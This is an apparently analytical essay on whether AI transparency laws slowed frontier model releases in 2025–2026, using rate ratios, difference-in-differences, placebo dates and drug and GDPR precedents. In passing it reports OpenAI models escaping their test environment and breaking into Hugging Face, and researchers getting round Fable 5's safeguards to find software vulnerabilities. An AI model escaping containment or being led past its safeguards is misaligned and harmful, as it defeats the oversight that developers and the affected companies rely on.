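People can also be the limit. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that human review would become the bottleneck if staff couldn't check code as fast as Claude writes it. *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* adds that legal approval, marketing plans and safety testing take time however quickly AI writes the software.

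AI assistance could make the same legal duty reduce a lab's release rate by a larger percentage. Suppose a lab spends 60 days on research and then 20 days preparing the release, and starts the next model only when both are done. A duty that adds 5 days lengthens the cycle from 80 days to 85 and cuts the release rate by about 6%. If AI then halves the research time, the lab releases models much more often, but the duty now lengthens the cycle from 50 days to 55 and cuts the release rate by about 9%.

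Safety incidents can also cause delays. 爱范儿 reported that OpenAI paused training of more powerful models after its models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra had to wait for new safety measures. The gap before GPT-6 Astra was still no longer than usual for OpenAI, so the pause does not show in the release dates. Federal orders restricting particular models also slowed some releases that summer, and neither transparency law prompted those orders.

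Removing these delays from the estimate can be a mistake. If OpenAI's framework, which SB 53 makes binding, called for the new safety measures, then SB 53 caused part of the wait for GPT-6 Astra, and subtracting the whole delay would remove some of the slowdown the analyst is trying to measure. If OpenAI would have waited anyway, the delay is a confounder. The analyst needs to know why OpenAI waited to tell which case applies.

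### How the assumed trend changes the answer

Release counts can't separate all these causes, because the same total fits many combinations of them. Suppose that, without the laws, AI assistance would have raised the release rate by 30%, smaller updates by another 30% and competition by 10%. The counterfactual ratio is then 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.86, compared with 1.78 on Segreto's list, so the laws would have removed about 4% of releases. If AI assistance would have added only 20%, the counterfactual ratio is 1.72, and there were about 4% more releases than expected. Nobody knows the effect of AI assistance on release rates to within ten percentage points.

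An analyst can still set bounds by trying a range of counterfactual ratios. If the release rate would have multiplied by *g* without the laws and actually multiplied by *r*, then

drag = (*g* − *r*) / *g* = 1 − *r* / *g*

The table applies the formula to three of the observed ratios: Segreto's list, the flagship list for January to July, and Keenable's broader list.

| Counterfactual ratio | Drag, Segreto (1.78) | Drag, flagship list (1.22) | Drag, Keenable (1.13) |
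|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no growth) | −78% | −22% | −13% |
| 1.5 | −19% | 19% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 11% | 39% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 51% | 55% |

Negative drag means that developers released more models than the assumed trend predicted. The assumed trend was probably too low, so negative drag is not a good reason to conclude that the laws sped up releases.

On each list, drag is zero when the counterfactual ratio equals the observed one. With the same release dates, assuming that Segreto's count would have grown 1.5 times without the laws implies no slowdown, while assuming 2.5 times implies that the laws removed more than a quarter of releases. Both assumptions are within the range of past growth, since Keenable's count grew 2.6 times in 2024 and 1.5 times in 2025.

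These percentages leave out chance variation. The exact interval for Segreto's ratio ran from about 0.96 to 3.3. Drag could therefore be anywhere from −120% to 36% with a counterfactual ratio of 1.5, and from −32% to 62% with a ratio of 2.5.

The exercise is more informative about very large effects. If the laws halved the releases on Segreto's list, the rate would have grown almost 3.6 times without them, well above any yearly rise on either his list or Keenable's. AI-assisted research might have produced unprecedented growth, but anyone who claims an effect that large should explain why 2026 would have been so exceptional.

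For smaller effects, even the way an analyst applies a past trend can change the sign. Segreto's release rate doubled from 2024 to 2025. The 2026 figures stop in mid-July, so the middle of that period is only about nine months after the middle of 2025, and a rate that doubles every year grows about 1.71 times in nine months. With a counterfactual ratio of 1.71, drag is −4%, which gives no sign that the laws slowed releases. If the analyst instead applies a full year of growth, the ratio is 2 and drag is 11%.

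## Looking for developers or models the laws did not reach

An analyst can avoid assuming a trend by finding developers or models the laws did not affect and measuring how their release rate changed over the same period. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For release counts, it divides one rate ratio by another:

effect = rate ratio of covered developers / rate ratio of developers not covered

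Suppose covered developers go from 20 releases to 30, while the others go from 10 to 18. The rate ratios are 1.5 and 1.8, and 1.5 / 1.8 = 0.83, so covered developers released 17% fewer models than if their releases had grown as fast as the others'. A before-and-after comparison of covered developers alone would show only a 50% rise.

The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. They don't have to start at the same level, because a constant difference cancels out. But "in parallel" can mean changing by the same percentage or by the same number of releases, and the choice can reverse the result. In the example, covered developers added ten releases and the others added eight, so a comparison of numbers suggests the law produced two extra releases. Percentages usually make more sense for groups of different sizes, but an analyst should choose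 the measure before counting releases.

The method also works only if the law had no effect on the comparison group. If the law slowed that group too, the method understates the slowdown. If customers, money or staff moved to that group because of the law, the method overstates the slowdown.

A comparison group also adds its own chance variation. The standard error in the example is √(1/20 + 1/30 + 1/10 + 1/18) = 0.49, compared with 0.29 for the covered developers alone. The 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.32 (a 68% fall) to 2.2 (more than a doubling).

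### State laws on AI in election campaigns

The method suits laws that apply in some places and not others. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) estimated how much AI-generated text and imagery 12,977 candidates for US office used between 2023 and 2025. Twenty-six states had passed laws since 2019 that banned deceptive AI content in elections or required campaigns to disclose it. The researchers could compare a state's candidates before and after its law took effect, then compare that change with changes in other states over the same years.

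The researchers found no overall difference (an estimate of −0.018 on their scale, with an interval from −0.059 to 0.023). Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content under a state law, but the researchers cautioned that this did not show the law was the cause. In another regression, which also drew on differences between states, they found about 15% more AI content where states banned deceptive uses. Simply comparing regulated and unregulated states could therefore have suggested that bans encourage AI use.

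Frontier releases lack this variation. A lab usually sells the same model in California, Europe and elsewhere, whereas a campaign in one state can largely ignore another state's election law. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, and each law began to apply to all of them on the same day.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. Engineers began using AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had just started with colleagues whose use had not changed. An engineer's output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools. But the goal applied to everyone from June 2025, so the researchers couldn't separate its direct effect from anything else that changed across the company at that time, and they did not estimate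 it.

### New drugs after 1962

Economists have looked for a way around this problem since the 1970s. In 1962, the US Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over human trials. According to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978), companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds not previously on the market) in 1957–1961, 93 in 1962–1966 and 76 in 1967–1971.

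Sam Peltzman's 1973 study had no comparison group. He fitted a model of demand for drugs to the years 1948–1962, used it to forecast introductions after 1962, and attributed the whole shortfall to the new rules. In his figures, annual introductions fell from 42 before the rules to 16 after them.

Grabowski and colleagues objected that the shortfall also reflected other changes. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, and safety tests had become more sophisticated and expensive. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had also made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that this caution would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

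Another economist, Martin Baily, had tried to account for the loss of easy discoveries by including the number of drugs introduced in earlier years. His model fitted the data up to 1969 well, but when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years, the estimated effect of earlier drug introductions almost disappeared.

They used Britain as a comparison group instead. They measured the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per dollar of research spending. The table shows their index, with 1966–1970 set to 100. The last column applies the difference-in-differences formula.

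| Period | United States | Britain | US change relative to Britain since 1960–61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 | – |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 | −59% |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 | −52% |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 | −16% |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The researchers used more detailed models to estimate that the US rules had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

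The last row shows what happens when the comparison group gets a similar law. Britain began requiring proof that drugs worked in 1971, and its productivity then fell faster than America's. An analyst who used 1970–1974 as the "after" period would conclude that the US rules had done little harm. Grabowski and colleagues estimated the British trend from the years before 1971 to avoid this.

Britain had some drug regulation even before 1971, having introduced safety reviews for new drugs in 1963. The researchers estimated a sudden drop of about 30% in British productivity that year, but with only 11 years of data they couldn't distinguish it from zero. US rules could also affect Britain directly. American companies had 38% to 47% of British prescription drug sales from 1962 to 1974, according to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, and British companies developed many drugs with the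 US market in mind.

The researchers reduced this spillover by counting only drugs discovered in each country, and argued that any that remained would make their estimate too low. This addresses the spillover well, but it does not show that the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. The British figures began in 1960, which left only two years to check.

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, pointed out that new drug introductions had also fallen in England, France and West Germany, and concluded that the cause was a worldwide lack of research opportunities. Grabowski replied that those countries had tightened their own rules, and that the US rules would also reduce introductions abroad. For the same reasons, a slowdown among Chinese AI labs would not be enough to rule out the transparency laws as the cause of a slowdown among the developers they cover.

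### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

Like the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies wherever they are based. This privacy law took effect on 25 May 2018 and covers any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law had driven out about a third of existing apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%.

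They acknowledged that the law's reach made unaffected apps hard to find. As a check, they looked at Apple's App Store, where the number of new apps had also roughly halved by late 2018.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, replied that the study had no control group and had missed Google's large-scale removal of outdated and low-quality apps, which started at around the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no comparable drop in its number of apps.

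This is a strong objection to the finding about existing apps but a weaker one to the finding about new apps, because Google's purge can't explain why fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store. But the GDPR covered both stores, so the similar falls rule out only causes specific to Google. Developers everywhere could have been making fewer apps for some other reason.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, a method that requires no comparison group. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. Developers who had already left the market could not answer, so the true shares may be higher.

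Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used American technology start-ups as a comparison group for European ones, with investment data from July 2017 to September 2018. Investment trends in the two regions did not noticeably differ before the GDPR took effect. Afterwards, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added the rest of the world as a comparison and found much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and the date it took effect than afterwards.

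The main weakness is that the law could affect American start-ups too. Those with European users had to comply, and California passed its own privacy law in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect. Both would make the measured effect too small. It could also be too large if investors moved money from Europe to the United States. If each region would otherwise have had 100 deals and investors moved five, the counts would be 95 and 105. The measured fall would be almost 10%, although Europe had lost only 5% of its deals and the total across both regions had not changed.

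### Chinese labs

Chinese labs are the most obvious comparison group for American ones. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes their models as a separate near-frontier group, typically 6 to 12 months behind those of the leading American labs. Anyone can download and modify these Chinese models.

The European rules cover any general-purpose model on the EU market, and SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign developers. A Chinese lab escapes these duties only if it stays out of the market or its models fall below the thresholds, and outsiders often can't tell whether a model is below them. A lab with no staff or assets in Europe may worry less about a fine, so "less affected" describes Chinese labs better than "unaffected".

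新智元 reported at least 28 Chinese flagships by 22 September 2026, but there is no matching figure for the same months of 2025. The five American labs went from 11 releases to 17 on the flagship list, including Grok 4.3 Beta and the two Muse Spark updates. The table shows how the comparison would turn out for several possible Chinese counts in 2025.

| Chinese flagships, 1 January to 22 September 2025 (assumed) | Chinese rate ratio | US ratio divided by Chinese ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
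|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.24 to 1.8 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.38 to 2.6 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.52 to 3.4 |

Depending on the missing number, the apparent 34% slowdown could become a 32% speed-up, and chance could explain either. The interval would lie entirely on the slowdown side of "no effect" only if the Chinese labs had released five or fewer flagships in those months of 2025, which would mean their releases grew more than fivefold in a year.

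Chinese releases also depend on American ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance and others reverse-engineer it, partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If a law delays an American model by two weeks, a Chinese model trained on its outputs may also come out two weeks late.

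Comparing the two groups would then understate the law's effect. If a law cut American releases by 10% and, as a result, Chinese releases by 5%, the analyst would calculate 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95 and report a 5% slowdown, about half the true 10%.

It is also not safe to assume that the groups would have moved in parallel. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of tests, but only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the Chinese labs were on a different path, although catching up faster is not the same as releasing more often. Changes in US chip export controls or China's own chip production could also speed up or slow down Chinese releases without affecting American labs in the same way.

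A constant difference in safety testing time between labs cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, so only a change in that difference would affect the result. Cloutier and colleagues considered the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI test for longer than the Chinese labs Moonshot and Zhipu, and replied that long waits were nothing new. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release.

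The Chinese releases for 2025 are still worth counting. If American releases had collapsed in 2026 while Chinese releases kept growing, a worldwide lack of new ideas would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison could support a claim of a very large effect, but not one of 10% or 20%.

### Smaller models from the same labs

An analyst could instead compare a lab's largest models with its smaller ones. Both are built with the same funding, computing power and AI tools, so many confounders cancel out. In Europe, documentation and copyright duties still apply to the smaller models, so the comparison could measure only the extra effect of the stricter safety rules.

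This method can mislead because the same people often work on both large and small models. A lab that can prepare six large and six small models a year might release five large and seven small ones if new paperwork slows its work on large models. The method would then give (5/6) / (7/6) = 0.71, a 29% slowdown, although large-model releases fell by only 17%. If the paperwork instead delayed the whole legal team and the lab released five of each, the method would show no slowdown.

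The order in which a lab releases the models in a family may be more useful. If safety reports delayed the largest models, smaller ones would tend to come out first. OpenAI released o3-mini 75 days before o3 in early 2025, but neither law applied yet. In autumn 2026, the top model came first in the Claude 5.5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 families. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra 19 days before it released the cheaper Sol and Luna, according to 新智元.

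This is mild evidence against a long delay specific to the largest models, but labs have other reasons to release their best model first. It attracts the most attention, and they may use its outputs to train the smaller ones.

### Developers outside the Code of Practice

Meta did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act binds both companies anyway, so comparing signatories with other companies could show whether the Code slows releases, but not whether the law does.

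xAI belongs with the signatories in such a comparison, because the chapter it signed contains the risk assessments and Model Reports that are most likely to delay a launch. That leaves Meta alone in the comparison group. For the twelve months on each side of 2 August 2025, dividing the rate ratio of 2 for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by Meta's ratio of 1 gives 2, with an approximate interval from 0.11 to 37.

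Even if Meta had released more models, it would be a poor comparison. It chose not to sign the Code of Practice, and its reasons might also affect how often it releases models. Cloutier and colleagues also wrote that Llama 4, Meta's last flagship before the obligations applied, had "squashed" the momentum of open models. A company recovering from a disappointing model may take a year over the next one with or without a Code of Practice.

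### The same model in two markets

The European rules also allow a comparison in which each model serves as its own control. An analyst can record how many days after its American launch a model became available in the EU, then compare the average delay before and after 2 August 2025. A chip shortage or a difficult training run would delay both launches equally, so it would not change the gap between them.

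If the average delay rose from 2 days to 16, the European rules would be a plausible cause, although privacy or competition law could also be responsible. If it stayed at zero, the rules could still have slowed releases, because a lab that prefers to launch everywhere at once might delay both launches until its European paperwork is ready. The comparison also cannot show whether SB 53 delayed releases, unless labs start launching models in other states before California.

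### Placebo dates

Without a good comparison group, an analyst can still check how often the method gives a false alarm. The analyst repeats the calculation at several placebo dates, on which nothing relevant happened, and sees whether the change at the real date stands out. The table shows the results for the flagship list, counting releases in the three months before and after each date. All the placebo windows end before the GPAI obligations began to apply.

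| Dividing date | Releases before | Releases after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2024 | 2 | 0 | −100% |
| 1 December 2024 | 1 | 4 | +300% |
| 1 January 2025 | 0 | 5 | Rise from zero |
| 1 February 2025 | 0 | 7 | Rise from zero |
| 1 March 2025 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 April 2025 | 5 | 3 | −40% |
| 1 May 2025 | 7 | 2 | −71% |
| **2 August 2025 (GPAI obligations)** | **2** | **2** | **0%** |
| **1 January 2026 (SB 53)** | **5** | **3** | **−40%** |

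The last row shows that frontier releases fell by 40% when SB 53 took effect, but releases fell at least as much at three of the seven placebo dates, so the drop is not unusual. Two of those three falls follow the same burst of releases in February 2025, which shows how much a few launches can affect a result.

Placebo dates can also test a comparison group. If American and Chinese labs were already growing at different rates between 2024 and 2025, before either law applied, an analyst would have little reason to expect parallel growth afterwards. Similar growth rates in those years would make the comparison more credible, though they wouldn't rule out a later change in chip supply.

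The short history of frontier models limits what placebo tests can show. Overlapping windows reuse the same releases, so they don't count as separate tests. Only four separate six-month windows fit between mid-March 2023, when Segreto's list begins, and August 2025. With four placebo dates, the fall at the real date would be the largest of the five by chance one time in five. Lowering that chance to one in twenty would require 19 placebo dates, or nine and a half years of releases.

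## Testing the method on a delay known to have happened

In June and July 2026, the US federal government delayed two flagship models. Neither transparency law was involved, but the dates are public, so an analyst can check whether the usual measures detect the delays. Measures that miss them would also miss delays of the same size caused by SB 53 or the GPAI obligations.

### The federal interventions

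President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days for review over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

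The government stepped in before the framework existed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. Officials had tried to get the company to hold the models back, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

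Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the company had trained a new filter to block the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

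OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners only. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had requested the limited launch, and the company planned a general release "in the coming weeks". The law firm Steptoe put the number of approved organisations at about 20. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre then examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 7 July. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

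A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The dispute is about who was responsible for the delay and doesn't change how long customers waited.

### Running the test

GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. The table compares the actual record with one in which OpenAI released the model to everyone on 26 June and nothing else changed.

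| Measure | Actual record | GPT-5.6 public on 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs' flagships, January to October 2026 | 19 | 19 |
| Five labs' rate ratio, twelve months on each side of 2 August 2025 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's average gap since GPT-5 | 67 days | 67 days |
| OpenAI's gap before GPT-5.6 | 77 days | 64 days |
| OpenAI's gap after GPT-5.6 | 61 days | 74 days |
| Wait between limited and public launch | 13 days | 0 days |

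The delay does not change the annual count, the rate ratio or the average gap. The average gap stays the same because the delay made one gap longer and the next one shorter by the same amount. Even if the delay had also pushed back OpenAI's next two flagships by 13 days, the average gap without the delay would have been 65 days instead of 67. With only seven gaps, the standard error of that average is about nine days.

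The 77-day gap before GPT-5.6 doesn't stand out either. Before the executive order, OpenAI went 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 84 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The loss of access to Fable 5 is even less visible in the release dates, because the flagship rule uses only the first day of public access. The model counts as a release on 9 June, although customers had no access for 19 of the next 22 days. A measure of availability does capture the loss, since Fable 5 was off the market for 23% of the 84 days before Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1.

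Other people's release lists can hide a delay in the same way. Iacono noted that access to Fable 5 had been restored in July, but listed GPT-5.6 only as a 9 July release. An analyst using that list would have no reason to suspect that OpenAI had launched the model to selected partners two weeks earlier.

The delay does change the half-year count, because it pushed GPT-5.6 past the end of June. The five labs released nine flagships in the first half of 2026, 10% fewer than the ten they would have released if GPT-5.6 had been public on 26 June. The same delay two weeks earlier or later would not have changed the count.

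The omission of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from the flagship list affects the annual comparison more than the GPT-5.6 delay does. Meta released the model on the same day as GPT-5.6, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Adding it raises the total for August 2025 to July 2026 from 18 to 19, and the rate ratio from 1.6 to 1.7.

An analyst could also treat 12 June, the date of the export-control order, as if it were the date of a new law. The five labs released six flagships in the 92 days before that date and eight, including Muse Spark 1.1, in the 92 days from it. The count rose by a third while the government was keeping one flagship off the market and limiting access to another. In the same two periods of 2025, it fell from four to three.

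### Launch histories

A launch history records a model's planned release date, its actual release date, and the developer's stated reason for any difference. It measures delay directly, with no need to estimate how many models the developer would otherwise have released.

| Model | Earlier date | Public access | Measured delay | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public from 9 June; withdrawn 12 June | Restored 1 July | 19 days without access | Export-control order |
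| GPT-5.6 | Limited launch on 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | No planned date published | Early September | Unknown | OpenAI's safety framework |

The planned date is the hardest to find. GPT-5.6 is unusual because OpenAI announced the model before releasing it to the public. Talks with officials may have delayed the launch before 26 June, in which case 13 days is too low. It could also be too high, because OpenAI might have limited access for a few days even without a request. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that uncertainty about the model's cyber capabilities was one reason for a phased release.

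The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was delayed, but not for how long. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability that requires stronger safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. This pause did not necessarily delay the launch by two weeks, because other work on the model could have continued.

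Some disruptions to a lab's work don't delay its releases. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. A lab could respond to a disclosure law in the same way and still launch on time, but the work those people had been doing before would suffer.

Launch histories may also show delays caused by the transparency laws. In their statements about these three models, the companies blame a federal order, a federal request and OpenAI's own framework. They don't attribute any delay to SB 53 or the GPAI obligations. Three launches are too few to establish that the laws have never delayed a model. A proper search would cover every flagship model since August 2025 and compare launch announcements, system cards and European release dates.

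If such a search found nothing, that would be fairly good evidence against long delays. OpenAI criticised the government's access process in the GPT-5.6 announcement, and Anthropic publicly disagreed with the export-control order on the day it arrived. Labs that object openly to a delay of two or three weeks would probably also mention one caused by a transparency law. They would be much less likely to mention two extra days of legal review.

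Astra is the closest of the three to a delay that SB 53 might have caused. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). SB 53 makes those requirements enforceable. Midas had already accused OpenAI of ignoring them with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company may have wanted to avoid a second accusation.

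But most of the delay would probably have happened without SB 53, because OpenAI had other good reasons to wait. It first published the framework in 2023, and its models had just broken into another company. OpenAI also wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and SB 53 is a poor explanation for precautions the framework didn't contain.

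A developer can also remove a promise that might delay a future model. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said it was concerned that pausing while competitors continued could make the world less safe, so the timing alone is weak evidence that SB 53 was the reason. Still, analysts should check which version of a framework applied at each launch.

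### Handling the affected months

The federal interventions fall in the period after both transparency laws took effect. An analyst who attributed every delay in that period to those laws would blame them for the wait for GPT-5.6. There are several ways to prevent this:

- **Exclude the affected weeks.** Leave out 12 June to 9 July in both years, so that the remaining months still match.
- **Code the model separately.** Give GPT-5.6 the date of its limited launch, 26 June, and mark it as delayed by the federal government.
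- **Stop before the order.** Count only releases from 1 January to 1 June, the day before Trump signed it.

The table applies each method to the January-to-July comparison of the five labs, with Muse Spark 1.1 included.

| Version | 2025 | 2026 | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, January to July | 9 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Without 12 June to 9 July | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 dated 26 June | 9 | 12 | 1.3 |
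| 1 January to 1 June only | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |

Excluding the weeks or changing the date makes almost no difference. Stopping before the order lowers the ratio to 1.0, but the exact 95% interval is 0.33 to 3.1, so this isn't evidence of a slowdown. The analyst should publish the full comparison alongside at least one of the others, because readers may disagree about which months to trust.

Even the shortest window isn't completely free of federal influence. By the end of June, Anthropic had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so the work began in April. Preparing for federal testing could have taken up staff time before Trump signed the order.

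Federal influence also continued after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became available. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. On 3 August, an official said the administration had finalised the testing framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September.

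The order's 60 days ended on 1 August 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models the next day. If releases slowed that month, a count of them couldn't show whether the federal framework or the threat of European fines was the cause. If government testing delayed every flagship release by the full 30 days, and labs otherwise kept a steady pace, the count for the following year would fall by about 8%. The delay would be much shorter if labs let the government test a model while they finished their own checks. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the text of the framework or the labs' launch plans.

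The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. Whether or not that is right, the Fable 5 order gave developers a reason to cooperate. Seeing the government force a rival's flagship off the market may influence a company's launch timing much more than a possible $1 million penalty under SB 53.

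### The August lull and the September burst

On 19 August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described frontier AI development as "sort of paused". Two weeks later, four leading developers released models within three days. It looks as if something had delayed the releases.

The three leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did have a lull. The flagship list has no releases from them in the 54 days between GPT-5.6 on 9 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. But the previous two years had four longer gaps, the longest lasting 146 days. Assuming a Poisson process at these labs' average pace in 2026, any particular 54-day period has about a 14% chance of containing no releases. The chance of a gap like this at some point in a year is higher, because a year contains several such periods, and Siegler commented on this one because it had already been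 quiet.

August also had releases outside that narrow group. Meta and xAI each updated their flagship models, and Google was updating its cheaper ones. Google announced Gemini 3.8 in early September, and Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, described it as the second iteration in under a month.

The burst began on Tuesday 1 September with Fable 5.1 and a new version of Mythos. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, according to IT之家. The pace stayed high later in the month, when *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) covered further models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

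Near such a burst, the end date of a count strongly affects the release rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released eight flagships in 2026 by 31 August and ten by 8 September, so extending the count by eight days raises their daily release rate by 21%.

Federal vetting is one possible explanation for the lull. The White House planned to discuss the framework with developers on 4 August, and Astra's announcement came exactly 30 days later, the longest period of early access the order allows. The timing fits a wait for government testing but could easily be a coincidence. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, and Axios reported that developers still didn't know how long reviews would take. Meta and xAI released models in August, although outsiders can't tell whether the framework covered them.

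Caution is much better documented, at least for OpenAI, which described its pauses publicly as they happened and did not restart its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. But the gap before Astra was no longer than usual for the company, and OpenAI's caution can't explain why Anthropic and Google released no flagship models in August.

Anthropic shows little sign of having slowed that summer. It released Opus 5, which the flagship rule leaves out, on 24 July. Using a broader list, 新智元 found that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

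Release dates from earlier years give little support to Altman's explanation that the burst came from the end of the summer holidays. Anthropic and OpenAI both released flagships in the first week of August 2025, and none of the five labs released one that September. Holidays could have shifted a launch by a week or two in 2026, but they don't reliably lead to few releases in August and many in September.

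Siegler also mentioned that labs might have been cutting spending before going public or might have run out of computing power. Either could slow one company, but a chip shortage would be unlikely to end at four companies in the same week. Competition could explain why the launches came so close together, since a developer with a nearly finished model has a reason to release it when its rivals do.

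The lull most likely resulted from a combination of OpenAI's safety work, competition and chance, perhaps with some federal vetting. The launch histories contain no evidence that the start of European enforcement on 2 August caused it, though an analyst who saw only the monthly counts could have drawn that conclusion.

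## Checking release counts against capability progress

A release count gives every model the same weight, however much it improves on the last one. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 counts as a flagship release, but it scored 149.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general capability scale, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0. Claude Fable 5 counts the same, though it scored almost five points more than Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8.

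Release counts can be a poor measure of technical progress. Smaller, more frequent updates raise a lab's count without speeding up its progress, and a lab that keeps a strong model for its own staff may release less while advancing more. SB 53 could encourage labs to keep models in-house, because it requires a transparency report only when a lab makes a model available to outsiders.

### Models in use before the public gets them

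Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its researchers already had it in March, when the company polled them on how much it helped. Anthropic's charts mark the model twice, once for internal access and once for release. The poll does not show how long staff had used the model before the announcement.

Ordinary customers waited longer for a similar model. They got Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. Fable 5, which was more capable than either, came out on 9 June, at least ten weeks after the poll. The flagship list and Epoch AI's table of scores both omit Mythos Preview, the most capable model Anthropic's staff were using that spring.

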